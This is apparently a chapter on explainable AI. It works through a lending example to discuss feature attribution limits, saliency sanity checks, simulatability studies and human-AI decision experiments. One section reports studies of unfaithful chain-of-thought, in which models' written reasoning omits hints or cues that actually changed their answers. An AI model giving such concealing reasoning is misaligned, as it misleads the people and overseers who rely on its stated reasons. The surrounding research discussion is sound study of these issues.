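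Anyone can understand how this model works, but by itself it shows only that individual preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. To learn whether they do so in real cities, researchers need evidence about why people move, and they collected some limited evidence about twenty years later. Many details make no difference to what people learn from the model, so they don't need to know which programming language someone used, which coin moved when, or even whether it ran on a computer.

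Sullivan thinks the same is true of many neural networks. Knoks and Raleigh report that she contrasts a network that detects melanoma with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from their photographs. She thinks that the melanoma network can help people understand how to classify moles, but that the other can't help them understand how sexual orientation relates to appearance. Both are opaque, and she attributes the difference to the evidence linking them to the world.

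The lender's table is the reverse, a model that is easy to understand but has a weak link to the world. It shows how much a missed payment counts, but not what missing one reveals about a borrower. People who miss payments may be careless, or many of them may have been ill. The lender would have to study its borrowers to find out.

Opacity can make link uncertainty harder to reduce, which is a problem for Sullivan. Schelling chose what each part of his model stood for, so researchers knew what to look for in real cities. Knoks and Raleigh note that nobody initially knows what the internal features of a trained network represent. Until researchers find out, they can't test whether those features correspond to anything real. Sullivan's position is most convincing when people ask about clearly labeled inputs and outputs, such as repayment records and defaults, and less so when scientists hope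 to learn from patterns that emerged during training.

### Understanding as ability

Fleisher's definition already requires people to be able to use an explanation. Some philosophers go further and equate understanding with what a person can do. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez adopts a view he finds in the work of Jaakko Kuorikoski, Petri Ylikoski and Henk de Regt, that understanding something means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a desired change. Being able to repair a system, profit from it or game it is also a sign of understanding. On this view, the borrowers who raised their FICO scores by requesting higher credit limits understood something about the scoring model.

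This view is attractive because it lets others test understanding without guessing what someone is thinking. An officer who has studied an explanation should be able to answer new questions about the network. If the officer can't, a strong feeling of having understood is not evidence of understanding.

But people can have an ability for the wrong reason. An officer with a printed copy of the four-row table could read every score from it, much like Zerilli's observer who runs a copy of the system. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) holds that understanding requires skills rather than abilities, and that people must be responsible for having them. An officer who has learned how the network behaves from many past applications would presumably qualify, while one who reads the scores from the table would not.

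A better test can solve part of this problem by including questions that aren't on the card, such as what would happen if the lender changed the passing score. Whether the rest matters depends on the situation. For example, an applicant who asks which documents to bring gets equally good advice from either officer.

### Measuring whether people can predict a model

The most common test of this kind of ability asks people to predict the model's outputs. Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. Here, *simulatability* means how well a person who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. If $f(x_j)$ is the model's output on input $x_j$ and $u(x_j)$ is the user's prediction, then for $n$ new inputs

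$$\text{simulatability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,u(x_j) = f(x_j)\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for each prediction that matches and 0 for each that doesn't.

Suppose a loan officer has read several explanations saying that the applicant would have got the loan with a clean repayment record. All of them were for applicants with steady incomes, but the officer concludes that anyone with a clean record gets a loan. The officer then predicts the network's decisions for ten new applicants at a city branch and ten at a branch near a university:

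| Applicant has | Network's decision | Officer's prediction | City branch | University branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | Refusal | Refusal | 2 | 2 |
| Steady income only | Refusal | Refusal | 3 | 1 |
| Clean record only | Refusal | Loan | 1 | 5 |
| Both features | Loan | Loan | 4 | 2 |

At the city branch, the officer correctly predicts the network's decision for nine of ten applicants, so simulatability is 0.9. At the university branch, where many applicants have a clean record but no steady income, it is only 0.5, even though the officer understands the network just as well. Someone who knew nothing about the network and always predicted a refusal would score 0.6 at the city branch and 0.8 at the university branch, beating the officer at the second. A simulatability figure therefore means little without a description of the inputs and a comparison with people who saw no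 explanation.

What people have to predict also matters. Someone who uses the additive surrogate always predicts the network's decisions correctly at the original threshold of 60, but never its exact scores.

Simulatability suits an officer who wants to know which applications the network will refuse. It can suit an applicant planning for next year too, if the test includes altered versions of that applicant's file. But simulatability is an average, so a person can score 0.999 and still be wrong about the one case in a thousand that matters most to a regulator. It also doesn't show whether someone can judge if a reason is fair, find an error in a file, repair the network or explain why borrowers default. A person could predict every decision in the test and still be mistaken about which features the network uses, as in Rudin's example about race.

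### What the four people need

Páez uses a scheme by Richard Tomsett and colleagues to sort the people around a model by role. Creators build the model, operators enter data, executors act on the outputs, decision subjects are affected by the results, and examiners check that the system is safe and lawful. The lender's developer is a creator, and the loan officer is both an operator and an executor. Páez doesn't expect doctors or parole officers to learn as much about the models they use as a computer scientist would.

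Applied to the lender, the different accounts of understanding suggest roughly the following needs:

| Person | Questions they must be able to answer | Least understanding that suffices | Does knowing the mechanism help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which facts led to the refusal? Are they correct? What would have changed the decision? Was the reason fair? | This one output, what the lender counts as a missed payment, and why it counts | Hardly ever |
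| Loan officer | Which applications will the network refuse? What does it leave out? When should I overrule it? | Its overall behaviour, and the kinds of case where its scores are unreliable | Occasionally |
| Developer | Why are some scores wrong? What will happen with new kinds of applicant? What else will a repair change? | Its overall behaviour, and the parts of the mechanism that affect the repair | Often |
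| Regulator | Do unlawful criteria affect the scores, directly or through other features? Which groups lose out? | Its overall behaviour across groups, and how the lender chose its data and target | Sometimes |

Applicants may need to understand very little about the model. If they were refused because of a missed payment that was someone else's, they can contest the refusal after reading one accurate sentence about the reason for it. Páez's claim that understanding a decision requires some grasp of the whole model seems too strong for this purpose.

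His claim is more plausible when applicants make plans. Suppose the applicant clears up the repayment record and then leaves a salaried job to start a business. The network will give a score of 50, because the promised 90 also required a steady income. To avoid this mistake, the applicant needs to know how the two features interact. Planning also requires knowledge of causes in the world, which, as Buchholz pointed out, a counterfactual doesn't supply. An applicant would learn more about those causes from a debt adviser than from a diagram of the network.

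For example, the loan officer has to know that the network treats all missed payments alike when deciding whether to overrule a score because of a hospital stay. Knowing the mechanism might help with an applicant who has no credit history, since networks $A$ and $B$ would treat that person differently. But a warning that the network was never trained on such cases could also be enough.

The difference between the two networks matters more to the developer. Suppose the lender wants to enter values of $r$ between 0 and 1 for people with short credit histories. In network $B$, raising $r$ from 0.50 to 0.51 lifts the score of someone with a steady income from 55 to about 75. The developer can see this jump in the formula, but might miss it when trying only a few values. Páez agrees that developers need tools besides surrogates, because they also want to change how a model computes its outputs.

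The regulator can learn a lot by comparing approval rates and testing invented applications, but such tests cover only the cases somebody thinks to try. In a larger network, understanding the mechanism might reveal that a combination of address and name stands in for race, which would suggest further tests. The regulator also needs to know why the lender chose to predict repayment, which no study of the network can reveal.

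Predicting or checking the network's scores doesn't require any of the four to understand why people default. But they do need some of this understanding to judge whether a missed payment is a fair reason for refusing someone. That requires the kind of evidence Sullivan asks for, which comes from studying borrowers.

### Whether understanding can be specified without a purpose

We can sometimes tell that one person understands a network better than another without knowing what either wants to do with it. If a developer can answer every question about the network that an officer can, and more, the developer understands it better.

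Usually, though, each can answer some questions that the other can't. The developer may know the network's formula, while the officer knows that staff record an unpaid hospital bill as a missed payment. To say which of them understands the model better, we have to decide which questions matter more. Boge's objection to naming only a person and a topic applies here, because doing so leaves open what the person wants the understanding for.

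Complete understanding is nearly possible for a table with four rows, but not for a large network, so people have to choose what to learn first. Even scientists who want understanding for its own sake need a standard for when they have achieved it, and Páez reports de Regt's view that such standards change. In the seventeenth century, most scientists thought mechanics was intelligible only if bodies acted on one another by contact. In the eighteenth, after Newton's theory of gravitation succeeded, they regarded action at a distance as the model of intelligibility.

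We can therefore describe what kind of understanding someone has without specifying a purpose, by saying what they understand and which questions they can answer about it. But we need a purpose to say how much understanding is enough. A rule that requires applicants to "understand" their refusals is incomplete until it specifies what they should be able to find out, check or do as a result.

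## Whether explanation methods produce understanding

Suppose the lender is choosing between two new models that use the same two features as before. With either model, the lender grants a loan if the score is at least 0.2. Model A scores 1 if an applicant has both a steady income and a clean repayment record, and 0 otherwise. Model B starts at −1/2 and adds 3/4 for each feature the applicant has.

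| Applicant has | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 (refusal) | −1/2 (refusal) |
| One feature | 0 (refusal) | 1/4 (loan) |
| Both features | 1 (loan) | 1 (loan) |

An applicant with both features gets the loan under either model and asks how much each feature mattered, and the lender uses SHAP to answer. The earlier SHAP example compared an applicant with someone who had neither feature, but people usually use the average over many applicants as the comparison. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, all four combinations are equally common and both models have an average score of 1/4. This applicant scores 1, which is 3/4 above the average, and SHAP divides that 3/4 between the two features.

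Under Model A, someone who knows only that the applicant has a steady income would expect a score of 1/2, since half of such applicants also have a clean record. Learning about the income therefore raises the expected score by 1/4, and learning about the record then raises it by another 1/2. Under Model B, the expected score goes from 1/4 to 5/8 and then to 1, so each step adds 3/8. Averaging over the two possible orders gives income the same share in both models, and the record gets the same share as income:

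$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{3}{8} \qquad\qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8}\right) = \tfrac{3}{8}$$

Now suppose the applicant wants to leave a salaried job and borrow again next year. Without a steady income, the applicant would score 0 under Model A and be refused, but would score 1/4 under Model B and get the loan. The attributions are correct for both models, yet the applicant can't tell from them which outcome to expect. The lender could find out by entering the same file without the income.

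Attributions can also change while the model stays the same. If 90% of applicants have each feature, Model A's average rises to 0.81 and each feature's attribution is only 0.095. An applicant might conclude that income now hardly matters, although they still wouldn't get the loan without it.

### What attributions can't tell people

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is widespread. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over a comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have received on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used methods, have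 both properties.

The theorem concerns what a model does when one feature changes slightly. Suppose someone wants to know whether an applicant's score would rise or fall with a slightly higher income, and sees only the attributions. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all the models in which the score rises in a given way, that this person correctly answers "rises". Let sensitivity be the corresponding probability for models in which it falls in a given way. Then, however the person interprets the attributions,

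$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Someone who flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and someone who always answers "rises" gets 1 + 0 = 1. Reading the attributions does not guarantee a total above 1.

The reason can be seen in a model with a single feature, income. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the score minus the average score. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 and scores 50, which is also the average. Income then gets an attribution of 0, even if scores rise steeply around €30,000. If the developer lowers the scores of people earning over €100,000 enough to bring the average down to 30, the applicant's attribution becomes 20, although scores for people with incomes close to the applicant's are unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof uses changes like this, far from the case being explained, to show that any behaviour near that case is compatible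 with any attribution.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's.
- The comparison group includes people outside the small range that the question is about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

Yes/no features don't meet the first condition, so the theorem doesn't cover Models A and B, though they illustrate the problem. The theorem also describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce models for which reading attributions fails.

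Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested explanation methods on networks trained on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the methods to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Some simpler methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tables, but none clearly beat guessing on images. Nobody could have predicted which method would work without knowing a lot about the data and the model.

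Some methods remain reliable despite the theorem. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes, gives the right answer for small enough changes. People can also answer a well-defined question by running the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move a model's output by more than 1%. The check would never raise a false alarm and would catch over 90% of such effects, but it needs far more runs as the number of features grows.

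Freiesleben and König deny that results like these show explanation methods to be wrong. A simple explanation can't be faithful to every aspect of a complicated model, so each method describes some aspects and neglects others. This seems right about SHAP, since 3/8 is the correct answer to a question about differences from an average. But people often use it to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues mention medical researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for joining a clinical trial had no effect on a measure of patients' survival, though values near zero don't imply this.

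*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models in which the only relevant feature gets a SHAP score of 0. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 for everyone with a clean record. For everyone else, it outputs 0 if they have a steady income and 4 if they don't. If all four combinations of record and income are equally common, an applicant with a clean record and a steady income gets a SHAP score of 0 for the record and −1/2 for income. Yet the clean record alone guarantees an output of 1, whatever the applicant's income.

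One way to improve attributions is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions, and that grouped attributions can succeed in those cases. For the lender, a grouped explanation could assign Model A's whole score to having both features together and show that Model B adds points for each feature separately, so the applicant could tell the models apart. But with many features, there are far more groups than anyone could read about, so a method has to select which to show.

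### Saliency maps and networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether popular maps depended on the network at all. They pointed out that an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without a trained model, can produce strikingly similar images.

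"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. In the first, the researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the saliency maps again. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new images. If a map stays the same after either change, it can't reveal what the original network learned about images and their labels.

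Maps based on plain gradients changed in both tests, as did those from GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces sharper pictures, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Its maps still showed a bird's outline after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the label soon bore no relation to those in the original map.

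Later work weakened the case against the methods that failed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can explain some failures. If an image contains only a handwritten digit on an empty background, a map for an untrained network may highlight the digit too. They made images containing two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on labels that depended on only one of the objects. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the sanity check.

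*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a map of pure noise scores very well on these checks, because it never resembles the map before it. A faithful map may also rightly stay similar. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the grass in a picture, randomising the layers above them won't make the grass affect the output. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images to see which ones affected the output, Guided Backpropagation identified those parts better than the gradient methods that had passed the sanity checks.

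So the tests are a poor way to rank methods. The replies don't challenge the original point that a map can look convincing without showing what a network has learned. Freiesleben and König worry that researchers who choose explanations because they look intuitive will end up fitting them to people's expectations instead of to the model.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem in work on language models. In a common mechanistic interpretability procedure, researchers split a model's activations into many features and use a second language model to describe what each feature responds to. They then score each description by whether it predicts which texts activate the feature. These scores were broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights, so a description can be accurate about a feature even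 if the feature has nothing to do with what the model learned.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured whether explanations improved simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output, among 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would label a film review positive or negative, and others predicted whether a network would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year.

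The students made each prediction twice, first without explanations and then with them. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of that input. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the true answer.

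They compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the output will probably stay the same. The prototype method uses a network that classifies inputs by their similarity to known cases, and shows the most similar one. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would flip the output. The composite combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by type of data and then by type of test:

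| Method | Income records | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's gain on income records (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 percentage points) and the prototype method's gain in counterfactual tests. The evidence for these two gains is modest, because in 20 comparisons about one would look significant by chance even if no method worked. The study was also too small to rule out real gains elsewhere.

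One of the film reviews shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The network labelled the review positive, and Anchor gave the presence of "bittersweet" as the condition for that label. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words. Anchor's rule applied only to text containing "bittersweet", so students couldn't use it to predict that the label would become negative. Loan applicants face the same difficulty if they learn which features were enough for approval but not what would happen without them.

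Rudin would avoid this problem by using models that people can read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people understand such models in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that had either two features or eight. For each model, some people saw the formula and others saw only the predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

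In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight features with their weights were the worst at it, even compared with those who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same results.

The formula also made one of the model's mistakes harder to notice. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and nothing for bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this mistaken price than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted them. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and experienced loan officers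 might do better.

Results for images are mixed. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution methods with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. How much a method helped people understand a system varied widely between scenarios. Colin and colleagues conclude that improving existing attribution maps won't be enough and that researchers need to give people different kinds of information.

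### Feeling that one understands

People often overestimate how well they can explain familiar things, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, mention the flush toilet as an example, since most people's knowledge of how one works is less complete than they think. Someone who has read an explanation of a model could make the same mistake.

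Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. Students gave the composite explanations for income records an average rating of 5.1 out of 7, although the explanations improved their predictions by only 0.3 percentage points. LIME got the highest rating for the same data and improved predictions most, so the ratings weren't always misleading. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that a student who rated an explanation more highly was more likely to predict the output correctly, though their data don't rule out a small relationship.

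A newer study found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 volunteers on explanations that GPT-4, an older language model, gave for its own answers to yes/no questions. The volunteers saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

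Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict a model. In their sample, explanations led to two more correct predictions in a hundred, a gain that could be due to chance with so few volunteers. People's confidence rose much more than their accuracy. For an applicant or a loan officer, that could be worse than no improvement, because people who feel sure are less likely to check whether they are right.

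The volunteers' written comments suggest that they predicted the model's answers well when an explanation stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. One explanation described a programme that gives free school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a volunteer relied on a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to expect that the model would call police work dangerous.

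Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points on questions that added relevant background facts but fell by 2 points on a set of questions written by GPT-3.5. A lender who tests explanations on only one kind of question could therefore get a misleading result.

Some researchers save time by using language models in place of human participants. In the same study, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, far more than they helped people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations they are meant to test. If a language model can work out another model's answer on its own, its success is little evidence of what a loan officer would learn from the explanation.

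### Language models that explain themselves

Kunz and Kuhlmann distinguish descriptive explanations, which describe how a system works as faithfully as possible, from persuasive ones, which suit the listener's preferences to build trust and understanding. They examined 200 of GPT-4's responses. At least two of three raters saw an explanation in 137 of them, and 86 of those explanations contained illustrations such as examples. An illustration can help a learner without describing how the model found the answer. For example, someone who says that 12 divided by 4 is 3 might add that four people can share twelve slices of pizza equally, even though they didn't think about pizza while dividing.

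No two raters found the same explanation misleading. However, the raters were looking for explanations that argued for a wrong answer. An explanation can also mislead by giving good reasons for a correct answer that the model reached in some other way.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called *chain of thought*. This reasoning might seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes that in faithful reasoning, information from the prompt should affect the answer through the written reasoning. The reasoning should determine the answer and include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning should change the answer.

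Suppose the lender uses a language model to assess applications, and one file contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model recommends refusing the loan, and its written reasoning mentions only a missed payment. When the lender removes the note and repeats the assessment, the model recommends approving the loan, so the note affected the first recommendation. An applicant who read the reasoning would contest the missed payment without learning about the note.

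Researchers have run many experiments of this kind by adding hints to test questions. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, but gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and others found in 2025 that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, often admitted using a hint less than 20% of the time.

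The rate covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer. If the manager's note changed the recommendation in 100 files and the reasoning mentioned it in 20, the rate would be 20%. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would miss the note's influence in the other 80 files.

On these tests, reasoning models still mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other language models do, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). This remained true after the researchers allowed for false positives, in which a model mentions a cue that hadn't affected its answer. The researchers suspect that the cause is training that rewards models according to fixed rules, but they didn't have the technical documentation to confirm this for every model. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of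 the reasoning, so a figure from one experiment may not apply to another. A model's failure to mention a cue also doesn't show that the rest of its reasoning is false.

Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four:

- Ask for an answer without any reasoning. If the answer is the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
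- Insert a mistake into the reasoning and see if the answer changes.
- Rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same if it depends on what the reasoning says and not on its exact wording.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning wasn't necessary.

The second test can be hard to interpret because a model that gives the right answer despite an inserted mistake may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have used the reasoning and detected the mistake. The survey reports that models sometimes correct their own errors without the correction appearing in the text. In either case, the written steps don't fully account for the answer.

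Reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to succeed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found this, and later work showing that a model often keeps writing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also finds that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning contributes to the answer.

A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a difficult mathematical problem, but it can probably assess a loan application with two features without doing so. Its written reasoning about the application would be easy to read, but might have little to do with the recommendation because the model probably didn't need to write it out. The loan officer would learn more by changing one fact in the file at a time and rerunning the model.

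## Whether understanding leads to better decisions and safer systems

People who understand a model may still decide badly, miss its faults or treat applicants unfairly. Researchers usually study whether understanding helps by giving explanations to one group but not another and comparing how well the two groups perform. Few measure whether the explanations improved anyone's understanding of the model.

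### Decisions made with an AI's advice

Suppose the loan officer receives a recommendation to grant or refuse each loan, and then decides. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $a$ the share of right recommendations that the officer accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong ones that the officer accepts. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, so

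$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

An explanation that helped the officer tell good advice from bad would raise $a$, lower $b$, or both. A merely persuasive explanation would raise both $a$ and $b$. Suppose it raises $a$ from 0.90 to 0.98 and $b$ from 0.50 to 0.70. If the model is right 90% of the time, the officer's accuracy rises from 86% to about 91%. If the model is right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls from 74% to about 71%. So when an experiment uses a very accurate model, a merely persuasive explanation can appear to improve the officer's understanding.

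Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this weakness in earlier research. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, and others answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Other groups also saw explanations, such as words LIME highlighted in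 a review or a short argument one of the researchers prepared for a test answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so $a$ and $b$ both rose. For book reviews, the same kind of explanation seemed to help people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to see.

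*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared performance using Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g$ = −0.23). The second figure was −0.25 where people saw explanations and −0.21 where they didn't, and the difference wasn't significant.

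Their newer study, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers experiments with generative AI. AI agents found and read the studies, and the October run includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern is the same, but this time people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways.

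Language models' explanations might help more because they often contain facts and arguments about the case, while a heatmap only provides information about the model. For example, a loan officer could learn from one that seasonal workers often miss winter payments and catch up in spring, and make better decisions without understanding the model. But these explanations can also be too persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw explanations written to persuade.

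### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance (the share of wrong answers people accept) only if it saves them enough work. This could account for Bansal and colleagues' result, because their participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words couldn't save them much work.

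Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI's answer was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, the path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, 25 by 25. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when people earned more for right answers.

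These people learned nothing about how a model works, because the researchers had chosen the answers and drawn the paths themselves, without using a model. A path through a wall shows that an answer is wrong whatever produced it, so the experiment supports making answers easy to check more than making models easy to understand. The lender could similarly link each recommendation to the entry for the missed payment, so that the officer can see whose payment it was.

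People might also need to find out whether their decisions were right before they can learn from explanations. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines this possibility using the data from the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback, and none of them varied it experimentally, so these data can't show what effect feedback has. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their explanations still added nothing significant.

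### Doctors who receive right and wrong advice

The most direct evidence about harmful advice comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. Each diagnosed two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations.

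Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations had made the bias visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians may not have noticed the highlighting, may not have known what it meant, or may have understood it and trusted the model anyway.

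Other experiments with doctors differ in their results. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, and saliency maps added almost nothing to the AI's predictions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a small benefit for 76 dermatologists, of whom 34 improved with explanations and 20 got worse. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each and compared GPT-4's diagnosis alone with its diagnosis plus step-by-step reasoning.

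| Participants | Advice | Points added by the explanation | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 clinicians | Standard model | 1.5 | The intervals for the two gains overlap |
| The same clinicians | Biased model | 2.3 | 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2 |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Model for brain scans | 0.8 | Not significant |
| 76 dermatologists | Model for melanoma | 2.8 | P = 0.013 |
| 101 radiologists | GPT-4 | 7.2 | 95% interval from 0.3 to 14.2 |

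The interval for the biased model is wide enough that explanations might have done slight harm or might have made up for more than half of the 11.3 points that the clinicians lost.

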